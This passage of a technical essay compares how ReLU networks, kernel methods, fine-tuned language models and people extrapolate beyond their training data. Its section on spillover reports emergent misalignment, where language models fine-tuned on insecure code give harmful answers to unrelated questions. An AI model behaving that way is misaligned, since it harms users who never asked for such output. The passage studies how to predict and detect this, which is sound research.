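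Such a network can extrapolate correctly only if the true function is nearly linear along each ray. It failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots. Even a linear target needs the right training data. In one dimension, the kernel of a network without bias terms is x x′ when the two inputs have the same sign and 0 when they have opposite signs. Trained on the three example points, this network predicts exactly x for every positive input and 0 for every negative one, because none of the points has a negative input. Adding a training point at (−1, −1) would make it predict x for negative inputs too.

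In d dimensions, Xu and colleagues prove that 2d examples, one on either side of the origin along each of d perpendicular axes, are enough for the network to learn a linear function exactly. For randomly sampled data, they prove that the network converges to the linear function as the number of examples grows, if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. When they held one input coordinate constant during training, or kept some coordinates positive, errors outside the training data became much larger. Ordinary linear regression only needs inputs that span the space.

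With bias terms, extrapolation also depends on the kernel's tendency toward small functions. Trained on five points on the line from (−2, −2) to (2, 2), the kernel extrapolates with a slope of 0.78 instead of 1 on both sides of the data.

One remedy for nonlinear problems is to build the nonlinearity into the inputs or the architecture, so that the network only has to learn a linear function. In one test, a network that predicted the motion of stars attracting one another failed for masses and distances outside the training range. It succeeded when its inputs included, for each pair of stars, the mass times the displacement divided by the cube of the distance, which is Newton's formula up to a constant. Universal kriging is similar in that the analyst lists the trend functions in advance.

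### Certain of the class, far from any example

Straight-line growth can make ReLU classifiers extremely confident far from the training data. A classifier computes one score per class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that if you multiply almost any input by a large enough number, a ReLU network assigns some class a probability as close to 1 as you like.

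The proof uses only the final linear piece. Along a ray, each score eventually becomes a straight line, and unless two slopes are equal, the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit. In a two-class problem where the scores have slopes of 0.5 and 0.3 and no intercepts, the gap is 2 at a distance of 10, which gives a probability of 88%. At a distance of 50, the gap is 10 and the probability is 99.995%. Dividing all the scores by a constant is a common way to make a classifier less confident, but the classifier still becomes just as certain farther out.

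They contrast this with a classifier whose scores are sums of Gaussian bumps around the training points. Far from the data, every score returns to zero for the same reason a Gaussian-kernel prediction does, so the classes become equally likely. Suppose there are ten classes, the length-scale is 1, and the absolute differences between any two classes' bump weights sum to at most 10. Then their bound keeps every class probability within 0.01 of 0.1 once the input is about three length-scales from the nearest training point.

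The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum and so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues instead filled half of each training batch with noise images and penalised the network for confident answers on them. This lowered its confidence on noise and on unrelated kinds of images, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same.

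A Bayesian neural network puts a probability distribution on its parameters. Far from the data, its score and the error bar on that score both grow in proportion to the distance, so their ratio tends to a constant and the confidence levels off below 100%. If both grow by 1 per unit of distance, the usual approximation gives a limit of about 83% for two classes, which is still high for an input unlike anything in the data. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) adds a Gaussian process with a cubic spline kernel to the trained network. The kernel's variance grows as the cube of the distance, so the error bar outgrows the score and the confidence falls back towards 50%. The network's mean prediction doesn't change, so the classifier still picks the same class.

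### One layer normalisation bounds the prediction

Most large networks today include layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a layer, separately for each input, to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) extended Xu and colleagues' analysis to fully connected networks of any depth and to a wider class of activations. They proved that without layer normalisation there is always some training set for which the average prediction of infinitely wide networks is unbounded, whereas a single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps it bounded for every training set.

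The effect is easy to follow in a network with one hidden layer. The hidden units receive wⱼ·x̂, and across many random units these numbers have a standard deviation equal to the length of x̂. Dividing by the standard deviation removes that length and leaves only the direction. The ReLU kernel therefore becomes

k(x, x′) / √((1 + x²)(1 + x′²))

which equals 1 whenever its two inputs coincide. The inequality |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ √k(x, x), which confines every stationary-kernel prediction to a band, now confines this one. In the example the band is ±2.75. The prediction is 2.09 at x = 3 and 2.13 at x = 10, and it tends to 2.11. Without the normalisation, k(x, x) is 1 + x², so the band widens as fast as x does.

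Ziomek and colleagues tested finite networks with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units on points from a line, a sine wave and a parabola. The plain network continued the local trend at the edge of the data, while the networks with layer normalisation quickly levelled off. The position of the normalisation within the network made little difference.

They also used a dataset of 45,730 protein structures, training on 90% of the proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and testing on the larger ones. The target measures how far the atoms of a structure deviate from a reference. On unseen small proteins, all methods had an R² of about 0.6. On the large ones, the networks with layer normalisation scored 0.50 and the plain network 0.31. XGBoost, which adds up decision trees, scored 0.27 even though its predictions stay constant beyond the data, so bounded predictions alone were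 not enough to do well.

In another test, Ziomek and colleagues trained the networks to estimate age from photographs of faces. They left faces with one ethnicity label out of the training set and tested on them. The networks with layer normalisation again did best.

The guarantee depends on training by gradient descent from a random start, because Ziomek and colleagues also show that some parameter choices for a network with layer normalisation fit the data perfectly and still give unbounded predictions. A bounded prediction can also be badly wrong. On the toy line, the plain network was right and the normalised ones were not. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that for some datasets a user would want the trend to continue.

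### Falling back to the average

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) reported results that seem opposite to Xu's and Hein's. They found that as inputs become more unusual, the predictions of networks with high-dimensional inputs often approach the optimal constant solution, the single output that minimises the training loss when the input is ignored. For squared error, this is the average training output. For a classifier, it is the frequency of each class in the training data, so the network should become less certain on unusual inputs.

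They tested this on eight image and text datasets, using convolutional networks, a transformer and three loss functions. The unusual inputs included blurred or noisy photographs, sketches of objects the network had seen only in photographs, and skin images from patients in other countries. They measured how unusual a set of inputs was by training a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The network's predictions were closer to the optimal constant solution when the classifier's score was higher.

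Gaussian kernel regression does the same when the outputs are centred first, but nobody gave these networks a prior mean. Kang and colleagues explain the behaviour by what happens inside the layers. Each layer multiplies its input φ by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b and applies the activation, giving σ(Wφ + b). After training, W responds strongly only to the few directions in which the training data vary. An unfamiliar input lies largely outside those directions, so Wφ is small, and it shrinks further with every layer. Near the end of the network, little remains except the bias terms, which don't depend on the input.

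They tested each part of this explanation separately on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. As the images became more rotated or noisy, the size of Wφ fell in the later layers, and a smaller share of φ lay in the directions to which W responds. The final layers' computed output for an input of exactly zero closely matched the optimal constant solution. The same patterns appeared in a larger network trained on ImageNet, and in smaller ones with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

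The biases could end up near the optimal constant because they alone set the output when the input carries no signal, and the optimal constant is then the output with the lowest average loss. But the training loss doesn't directly push them there, since every training input does carry a signal. Their theorem covers only a simple case, a deep ReLU network with two classes and one bias term at the end. There the bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training points nearest the decision boundary, so it matches the optimal constant only if those points are typical of the whole set.

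Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. When they altered MNIST digits to fool the network, the internal signals grew instead of shrinking, and the predictions moved away from the constant. In a network that estimated age from faces, predictions moved toward the constant when they blurred the images, but the estimated age rose when they added impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. In both cases the unusual input happened to excite the directions to which the weights respond. They don't fully explain when predictions fall back to the constant.

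When a network does fall back to a constant prediction away from its training data, the loss determines that constant, much as the prior mean does for a Gaussian process. Suppose a system receives a reward of 1 for naming the right class out of ten, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A network trained to predict these rewards has an optimal constant of 0.1 · 1 − 0.9 · 4 = −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining, so falling back to these constants makes the system abstain. As Kang and colleagues added noise to the images, this system abstained increasingly often. An ordinary classifier falls back to the class frequencies, which don't include abstaining, so it kept guessing. On four datasets, the two systems received similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward predictor received considerably more on unfamiliar ones.

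### Scaled up or unfamiliar

Multiplying an input by ten and replacing it with something unfamiliar are different changes, and one kernel can respond to them in opposite ways. Take the ReLU kernel without bias terms, this time for inputs of many dimensions:

k(x, x′) = |x||x′| · (sin φ + 2(π − φ) cos φ) / 2π

Suppose the n training inputs all have the same length and are at right angles to one another. Let the new input have this length too, and let it be at right angles to all of them, so that it shares no direction with anything in the data. Every angle φ is then π/2, and the kernel between any two different inputs is |x||x′|/2π, which is the same for all pairs. No training point is more relevant to the new input than any other. Solving for the weights gives the prediction

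average output × n / (n + 2π − 1)

With 100 training points, the prediction for the new input is 95% of the training average, and with 1,000 points it is 99.5%. Multiplying the new input by t also multiplies the prediction by t, because the kernel is proportional to |x|. An unfamiliar input of ordinary size gets roughly the average, and the same input at ten times the size gets roughly ten times the average. Layer normalisation before the activation removes the factor |x|, so the prediction stays at roughly the average whatever the input's size.

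The results of Xu and Hein concern inputs that move outward along a ray, whereas Kang and colleagues' theorem assumes inputs of length at most 1, and their experiments used text and images, whose pixel values are bounded. High dimension matters because inputs can point in many unfamiliar directions. Ziomek and colleagues note that in very high dimensions most pairs of inputs are nearly at right angles, so the kernel is almost constant unless the inputs are large. They also note that a random training set is then very unlikely to meet the condition under which they prove that predictions are unbounded.

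*Exactness at Inference* (2026) also argues that both results are correct in their own settings, and gives three reasons. Softmax outputs can't diverge, normalisation layers limit the signals inside the network, and little except the bias remains for a distant input in high dimensions. The last two fit the evidence above. The first is weaker, because Hein and colleagues' networks also have softmax outputs, and their predictions approach certainty, not the class frequencies, as the input is scaled up.

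The paper adds that the fallback is in some respects the more dangerous failure, because people are less likely to question a plausible middling value than a prediction that rises sharply. This seems right for regression, where the network outputs only a number. A classifier that falls back to the class frequencies at least indicates uncertainty.

### Networks learn their kernel

The wide-network theory depends on the kernel staying fixed during training, but in most networks it changes. According to Simon and colleagues, whether it changes depends on how strongly the network's output is scaled at the start. With a factor of 1/√m, the weights barely move when the width m is large. With 1/m, each weight has to move much farther to produce the same change in output, and the hidden units adapt to the data.

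A network of finite width can show either behaviour, depending on how its output is scaled. In one demonstration, a network with 200 hidden units learns a function generated by a network with three. When the output is multiplied by 30, the weights hardly move during training, although the error falls. When it is multiplied by 0.1, the weights grow and line up with the directions of the three units that generated the function.

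A fixed kernel can't find those directions, so it needs more data. The theory of the fixed kernel is therefore often too pessimistic about real networks. Donhauser and colleagues proved the same barrier for kernels that treat all directions alike, including the fixed kernel of a fully connected network.

Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta (2026), in *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels*, measured how much training changes the kernel. They trained a network to predict the temperature below which a material becomes superconducting from its chemical composition alone. They then ran kernel ridge regression with the network's tangent kernel, computed once at the random starting parameters and once at the trained ones.

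| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 2.11 K |
| Kernel ridge regression, trained kernel | 2.24 K |
| Kernel ridge regression, untrained kernel | 21.7 K |

The trained kernel retains nearly all of the network's accuracy, so after training the network still behaves much like a kernel machine, with a kernel that nobody could have written down beforehand. The tenfold gap to the untrained kernel probably overstates what training contributes. The average transition temperature is about 17.5 K, so always predicting zero would give a smaller error than the untrained kernel's 21.7 K. Ridge regression approaches that prediction when the ridge parameter is large enough, so better tuning should have reduced the error. But even an error near 17 K would be about eight times the network's.

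Training also changed which materials count as close. CeCoIn₅ and YbRh₂Si₂ have no element in common, so a Gaussian kernel on their compositions would treat them as far apart, but they are near neighbours in the trained kernel. Physicists also group them together, because electrons in both behave as if they were very heavy, but this grouping was not in the training data. For a trained network, then, whether a new input is far from the data depends on the learned kernel rather than on distance in the original inputs.

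A more general formula covers kernels that change. Adding up the equation for df(x)/dt over the whole of training gives

f(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ k_t(x, xᵢ) (f_t(xᵢ) − yᵢ) dt

where f₀ is the network before training and k_t and f_t are the kernel and the network at time t. Pedro Domingos published this in 2020 and concluded that every model trained by gradient descent is approximately a kernel machine. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extend it to the methods that people use in practice, which take random batches of data and steps of finite size, including the popular optimiser Adam. The formula is less useful for forecasting than the fixed-kernel version, because it requires the kernel at every moment of training. Anyone who has that has already trained the network.

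Still, the formula helps separate what training can change from what it can't. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no normalisation, k_t(x, xᵢ) grows at most in proportion to |x|, whatever the parameters are at time t, and so does the sum. Guo and colleagues' theorems assume smooth activations and so exclude ReLU, but a finite ReLU network is linear far out along any ray anyway. Training sets the slope in each direction and which inputs count as similar, but it can't make the network follow a parabola or a sine wave indefinitely.

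The kernel changes more in some uses than in others. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that it changes little during language model fine-tuning, which would put fine-tuning close to the case where the fixed-kernel formula applies.

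## Do fine-tuned language models and people extrapolate like a kernel machine?

Fine-tuning takes a language model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on a small set of examples, such as a thousand answered medical questions. The examples largely determine how the model answers those questions. Its answers to other prompts depend on how the change carries over to them. If the tangent kernel hardly changes during fine-tuning, as the evidence cited by Simon and colleagues suggests, regression with that kernel should describe how the change carries over.

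Let f(x) be the score that the model gives to one particular answer when the prompt is x. Let f₀(x) be the same score before fine-tuning, and k the pretrained model's tangent kernel. Kernel regression that fits the examples exactly gives

f(x) = f₀(x) + kₓᵀK⁻¹(y − f₀)

where y holds the target scores and the f₀ in brackets holds the old scores at the training prompts. Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, write fine-tuning in this form. It is the posterior mean of a Gaussian process whose prior mean is the pretrained model. Where the kernel between a new prompt and every training prompt is zero, the prediction returns to what the model did before, not to a constant.

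Suppose developers train on a single prompt x₁ and raise the score there by 1. The formula then raises the score at any other prompt x by k(x, x₁)/k(x₁, x₁). If the gradients at the two prompts have equal length and a cosine of 0.3, the score at x rises by 0.3. Developers who don't want this can add a second prompt x₂ to the training set with its old score as the target. If the gradient at x₂ has the same length as the other two, and a cosine of 0.3 with the gradient at x₁ and 0.8 with the gradient at x, the score at x rises by only 0.07.

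### How close is fine-tuning to kernel regression?

The original theory of the tangent kernel assumed random starting parameters. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) extended it to pretrained ones in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They say fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour if the model's output changes by roughly its gradient times the parameter step, and that gradient stays roughly what it was before training.

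They tested RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million parameters, on 14 text classification tasks, with 16 or 64 examples per class. In most tests, they turned the task into filling in a blank. For example, they can append "It was" to a film review and compare the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". They compared ordinary fine-tuning with regression on the pretrained model's kernel. The table shows percentage accuracy with 64 examples per class.

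| Task | Fine-tuning | Pretrained kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| News topic (AG News) | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| Does one sentence imply another? (MNLI) | 68.7 | 60.4 |
| Does one sentence imply another? (SNLI) | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2 | 77.8 |

Malladi and colleagues report that the kernel consistently came within 90% of fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks, and that eight of these showed kernel behaviour. By their lenient thresholds, a task shows kernel behaviour if the linear approximation recovers half of the improvement from fine-tuning and the average relative change in the kernel is below 2.

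They trace the failures to the wording around the blank. For TREC, the added text was just a colon, which gives little indication of what belongs in the blank. Their theorem is consistent with this explanation, since it assumes that a sufficiently wide pretrained model can already do the task. Fine-tuning then needs to change the model only slightly, and a linear approximation is accurate for small changes. The theory is therefore better supported when fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has than when it teaches a new one.

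Developers can also keep the parameters close to their pretrained values during fine-tuning. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) add the penalty (λ/2)|θ − θ₀|² to the training loss, where θ₀ denotes the pretrained parameters. They prove an upper bound on the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation. They then train RoBERTa-base with LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

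| Task | λ | Distance the parameters moved | Gap to the linear model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (CoLA) | 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7 |
| | 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6 |
| | 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6 |
| | 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8 |
| | 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2 |
| | 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3 |

They read these numbers as confirming that a stronger penalty brings the two models together with almost no loss of accuracy. But the effect is modest. On CoLA, λ = 10 cuts the parameter movement by almost two thirds but the gap between the models by less than a quarter. On SST-2, λ = 1 cuts the movement by four fifths, but the gap grows. The theorem also assumes squared error and plain gradient descent, and the experiments use neither.

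If fine-tuning is kernel regression, we should be able to predict from the kernel matrix how well it will work. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed the condition number of that matrix from 32 training examples. Across four datasets, a lower condition number went with higher accuracy. Within a dataset, the condition number predicted little. When they varied which layers and weights to train on Yelp restaurant reviews, it ranged from 39 to 4,167 while accuracy stayed between 88.20% and 88.24%. They attribute such mismatches to comparing settings that train different kinds and numbers of weights.

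For larger models, the evidence is about the kernel's stability. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, tracked the tangent kernel of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B while tuning them with LoRA to judge the sentiment of financial news. The kernel's size changed, which alone only affects the speed of training, but its cosine similarity with the starting kernel stayed above 0.99. By their theorem, a cosine of 0.99 still allows an error in each step of up to 14% of the size of the starting kernel. Kowsher and Chen found that the average weight in every part of LLaMA-3-8B drifted by less than 0.011.

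Two kernel matrices can have a high cosine and still give different predictions. In the earlier example with 100 inputs and 1,000 training points, a Gaussian kernel learned about x₁ only through the small linear part of its matrix, yet deleting that part would leave a cosine of 0.995 with the original matrix. A high cosine may also be weak evidence of similar predictions in language models. Kowsher and Chen measured the effective rank of the kernel matrix, its trace divided by its largest eigenvalue, in three models including LLaMA-3-8B. It was between 1.5 and 5.2 at every token position they tested, so a few directions account for most of the kernel and largely determine any cosine.

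Wang and colleagues also used the kernel to choose training data. They started with 1,000 examples from a specialised field and added the 9,000 with the highest average kernel value from a pool of 1.8 million general ones. Averaged over medicine, finance, law and psychology, this raised Llama's score by 8.7 points, compared with 0.8 from the specialised examples alone. Randomly chosen general examples also helped, but less. So a kernel computed before training carries information about which examples will help on which tasks.

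### When training on one task must change another

Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which they call emergent misalignment. In another experiment, a model that learned to use archaic bird names began answering other questions as if it were in the nineteenth century. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues call such side effects fine-tuning spillover and prove a lower bound on them in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*.

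Consider a model that is linear in its parameters, which fine-tuning has to change by some amounts r on m training prompts.

1. A parameter step of length |Δ| changes the training outputs by at most σ|Δ|, where σ is the largest singular value of the matrix of training gradients. Fitting the examples therefore takes a step of length at least |r|/σ.
2. Gradient descent moves the parameters only in directions that are combinations of the training gradients.
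3. For each such direction, work out how much a step of length 1 changes the outputs on some other set of prompts, as a root mean square. Call the smallest of these values γ, the tangent-space overlap.

The root-mean-square change on the other prompts is then at least γ|r|/σ. A nonlinear model adds two errors, one because the gradients shift during training and one because the outputs are curved functions of the parameters. Both errors shrink faster than the main term as r gets smaller, so the bound still holds, up to a constant, if the required change is small enough.

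With a single training prompt x₁, this is again the ratio k(x, x₁)/k(x₁, x₁), averaged over the other prompts. Limiting the size of the parameter step doesn't reduce spillover, because the step is already the shortest one that fits the examples. Spillover stays small only if the training gradients point in directions that have little effect on outputs for other prompts. The theorem does not cover training on the other prompts as well, as with x₂ above. Older continual learning methods have a similar effect to this added training, because they remove from each update the part that would change protected outputs.

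Since γ is a minimum over all directions, the bound weakens as the training set grows. Some combination of a thousand gradients will probably have almost no effect on the other prompts, and the bound is then close to zero regardless of the actual spillover.

Awasthi and colleagues pretrained small models with 80 inputs on two populations, changed the labels of a few points from one, and measured the spillover, meaning the change on the other. With 32 altered points, the spillover rose with the number of directions the populations shared. Penalising parameter movement reduced that movement, but the spillover remained large when the populations shared many directions.

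In another test, they gave the second population the same centre but up to 80 times the variance, which put it farther from the altered points, and the spillover grew. A linear kernel implies this for a linear model, because a change in slope matters more at larger inputs, and the mean squared spillover is proportional to the variance. A Gaussian kernel would give the opposite result, because the effect of a change fades with distance. Without knowing the kernel, we therefore can't tell much about spillover from how far a prompt seems to be from the training data.

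They offer the theorem as a plausible explanation of emergent misalignment and say that it needs more detailed study in real language models. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) has since provided some evidence. It compared the gradients of individual training examples with the gradients of harmful answers from the fine-tuned model, and used the similarity to pick out the insecure code. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. It was 0.865 for a Mistral model, which shows a clear link, but only 0.604 for a Qwen model, where the link is slight.

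If the kernel is fixed before training, the pattern of spillover should also be predictable in advance. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activations on the evaluation questions, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, could be used to predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. This supports the general idea but not the formula, which uses gradients rather than activations.

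Early stopping is harder to fit into the theory. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that stopping early usually avoided emergent misalignment completely while keeping over 90% of the performance on the trained task. With one training prompt and a fixed kernel, 90% of the trained change would bring 90% of the spillover. With many prompts, gradient descent fits the directions with large eigenvalues first, so the spillover could come mainly from directions that it fits late. The scores might also shift steadily, with harmful answers appearing only once the scores pass some threshold. Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice was an exception, because the misalignment appeared early and could not be separated from learning the task.

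Spillover can follow a task's format instead of its subject. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports that a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell after the model was trained on multiple-choice opinion surveys. The paper's hypothesis is that training on the answer letters confused the model about letters in general.

### Defaults on unfamiliar questions

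Pretrained models also have limited knowledge, and fine-tuning examples can fall outside it. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue that a model can't learn much from the content of such examples, because nothing in its pretraining links the question to the answer. It can still reduce its training loss by learning which answers are common for that kind of question. They predicted that the model would later answer unfamiliar questions with this "blind guess".

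The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. To measure how unfamiliar a question was, they gave the pretrained model a few worked examples, asked it the question, and scored the answer. The fine-tuned models differed only in how the researchers labelled the fine-tuning examples.

One model was fine-tuned on MMLU questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. Another was fine-tuned on data in which the answers to familiar questions were also spread evenly, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, and the second model's approached 50% for B and 50% for C.

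On TriviaQA, they labelled the unfamiliar questions "I don't know" for one model, which then increasingly gave that answer to unfamiliar test questions. For a control model, they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels regardless of familiarity, and it gave that answer about equally often whatever the question. The behaviour therefore depended on which questions carried the labels, not just on how many did.

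The same held for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards instead of example answers. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so guessing at random among four letters scored −1.75 on average. The models guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining to answer also lost 3 points, and declined when it scored 0. Models trained to predict rewards showed a similar default, which matters once another system optimises those predictions.

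This resembles a Gaussian process's return to its prior mean, except that the training examples set the default. That default depends only on the outputs of the unfamiliar examples, whereas the optimal constant solution in earlier work by Kang and Setlur depends on all the training outputs.

A simple kernel reproduces the pattern. Let the similarity between two questions be 1 if they are the same question, plus c if both are unfamiliar. After training on n unfamiliar examples, the predicted change on a new unfamiliar question is

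average change on the unfamiliar examples × n / (n + 1/c)

With c = 0.1, ten unfamiliar examples move the model's answer to an unfamiliar question halfway from its pretrained answer to the average of the examples' answers, and a thousand move it 99% of the way. Familiar examples have no effect on it. Under this kernel, unfamiliar questions are close to the data because they resemble other unfamiliar questions, so what looks like a default far from the data would be ordinary interpolation from similar examples. This kernel is only an illustration, since Kang and colleagues did not measure the tangent kernel.

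*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that after three passes through the training data, Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly answered over 95% of the training questions about known facts, but only about 50% of those about unknown facts. It needed 20 passes to exceed 95% on the unknown ones. Under a fixed kernel, the errors on unknown facts would shrink exponentially. If they halved every three passes, about 1% would remain after 20, so the figures are at least compatible with a fixed kernel.

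Learning new facts can also damage a model's knowledge of old ones. To measure this, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) trains models either on known facts only or on an equal mix of known and unknown facts, and tests them throughout training on other known facts of the same kinds. A model taught to say "I don't know" may also refuse questions it could answer. To detect this, *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses test sets with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, some of them about invented concepts, so a model that always refuses gets only half of them right.

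Nobody has identified the measure of similarity that determines how learning one fact affects answers about another. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), researchers trained a model on facts about 64,000 individuals and found that it was overconfident when asked about people it had never seen, though less confident than about people in its training data. The paper does not identify which training individuals shaped those answers or what measure of similarity determined their influence.

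### Regression inside the prompt

Language models can also learn a function from examples in the prompt, without changing their parameters. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) asked which Gaussian process kernel best describes this learning. They drew random functions from Gaussian and Matérn-1/2 kernels, gave Qwen-3 models up to 49 noisy points as pairs of numbers, and asked for the value at a new input. The models' errors approached those of Gaussian process regression with the kernel that generated the function and were well below the expected error of copying the value at the nearest known input.

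A kernel was inferred by computing how probable each model's answers were under Gaussian processes with different kernels. For functions of one input, the answers were most probable under Matérn-1/2, the roughest kernel, and least probable under the Gaussian kernel. They were most probable under Matérn-3/2 for functions of two inputs, and under the Gaussian kernel for functions of three and four inputs.

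Akata and colleagues point out a flaw in the result for one input. Rough kernels have wide error bars, so almost any answer is fairly probable under them. In the three-point example with ℓ = 10, an answer of 2.9 at x = 3 is much closer to the Gaussian kernel's prediction of 2.97 than to Matérn-1/2's 1.81. But it is 29 standard deviations from the Gaussian kernel's prediction and only 2.5 from Matérn-1/2's, so this method would attribute the answer to Matérn-1/2.

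The researchers confirmed the problem by scoring the predictions of actual Gaussian processes in the same way, and the method attributed the Gaussian kernel's predictions to Matérn-1/2. They then allowed for extra noise in the answers, which they estimated from the data. After this correction, the language models' answers were more probable under smoother kernels, at least for some kinds of function, but a preference for short length-scales remained.

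Further training on functions from the Gaussian kernel with a long length-scale shifted the preference. This fine-tuning used either the correct answers or reinforcement learning with a reward for small errors. The next table gives the average log-likelihood of the 8-billion-parameter model's answers under that kernel after 2,000 steps. Values closer to zero are better.

| Functions to predict | Before | Trained on answers | Reinforcement learning |
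|---|---|---|---|
| From the Gaussian kernel | −6,390 | −3,830 | −3,990 |
| From Matérn-1/2 | −5,030 | −5,980 | −3,780 |

Training on answers and reinforcement learning both brought the model's answers closer to the Gaussian kernel on functions like those used in training. On rough functions, training on answers made the fit worse, but reinforcement learning improved it. Akata and colleagues take this as some evidence that reinforcement learning generalises better. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the changes on functions from the Gaussian kernel were much smaller.

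The experiment provides little evidence about extrapolation because the examples and test inputs came from the same range, 0 to 29. Its results can't show whether a model's predictions would return to a constant or continue along a line at an input of 60.

### How people continue a curve

Psychologists have tested how people extrapolate. The most direct comparison with a kernel machine is *The Human Kernel* (2015), by Wilson, whose spectral mixture kernel an earlier section described, Dann and colleagues. They showed people part of a curve on a screen and asked them to continue it. It is hard to learn a flexible kernel from a single dataset, but twenty people who continue the same curve give twenty answers to fit. The researchers treated these answers as draws from one Gaussian process posterior and searched for the kernel that made them most probable. In a simulation with a known kernel,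 the estimate from one draw missed the kernel's long-range part, but the estimate from 20 draws was close.

Twenty participants continued functions drawn from a Gaussian process with a rational quadratic kernel, under which similarity falls off slowly with distance. The kernel inferred from their answers had even heavier tails than the true one, so people let distant data influence their predictions more than they should have. A Gaussian kernel fitted to the data alone had tails that were too short.

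Forty other people extended a sawtooth and a step function. Many continued the sawtooth pattern, while the predictions of a spectral mixture kernel fitted to the same points soon returned to the prior mean. The comparison assumes that different people share one kernel, which Wilson and colleagues acknowledge is not quite true. They grouped the sawtooth answers into three clusters with clearly different continuations.

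When the data are noisy or sparse, people tend to predict a straight line, usually the one with slope 1 through the origin. Lucas, Sterling and Kemp (2012), in *Superspace extrapolation reveals inductive biases in function learning*, used Griffiths and colleagues' Gaussian process model of this tendency. The model is a mixture of kernels with prior probabilities of 0.5 for rising lines, 0.4 for falling lines, 0.09 for quadratics and only 0.01 for smooth functions with a Gaussian kernel. Data must be 50 times as probable under the smooth kernel as under the rising-line kernel for the two to have equal posterior probability. On the three example points, the model would continue the line.

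In a harder task, each participant saw two horizontal bars of lengths x and y and had to predict the length of a third. The 40 training examples all lay on one line in the (x, y) plane, but the test covered the whole square. Infinitely many functions agree on that line, so the training data can't determine the answers elsewhere. Participants still extrapolated well for five functions: x alone, the average of x and y, their product, the difference |x − y| and the larger of the two.

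Lucas and colleagues also rotated each problem by a quarter turn, which turns |x − y| into |x + y − 1|, for example. Rotation preserves the distances between points, so a Gaussian kernel would do equally well on both versions. People did worse on the rotated versions of all but the simplest function, with average errors 1.5 to 2.8 times as large, so distance alone doesn't explain how they extrapolated. The researchers' mixture model accounted for most of the answers once they added kernels for the product, difference and maximum, but they chose those kernels because the experiment used those functions.

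### What would break the analogy?

Almost any pattern of generalisation can be described by some kernel after the fact, so the kernel account can be proved wrong only if someone fixes the kernel first and then uses it to predict new behaviour. This is possible for fine-tuned models because the tangent kernel can be computed before training. One could predict the change in score on thousands of unrelated prompts, fine-tune the model, and compare the predictions with the results. The studies above test parts of this, such as accuracy on the trained task, the stability of the kernel, and the ranking of examples by gradient similarity.

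The formula makes two sharper predictions that an experiment could disprove. The change in score at every prompt should be proportional to the change targeted in training, so doubling the target should double the spillover. If raising the score at x₁ raises it at x₂, raising it at x₂ should also raise it at x₁. A strong effect in one direction and none in the other would contradict a fixed symmetric kernel, unless the gradients at the two prompts differed greatly in length. The symmetry test would need plain gradient descent, because Malladi and colleagues show that the kernel for Adam, the usual optimiser, is not symmetric.

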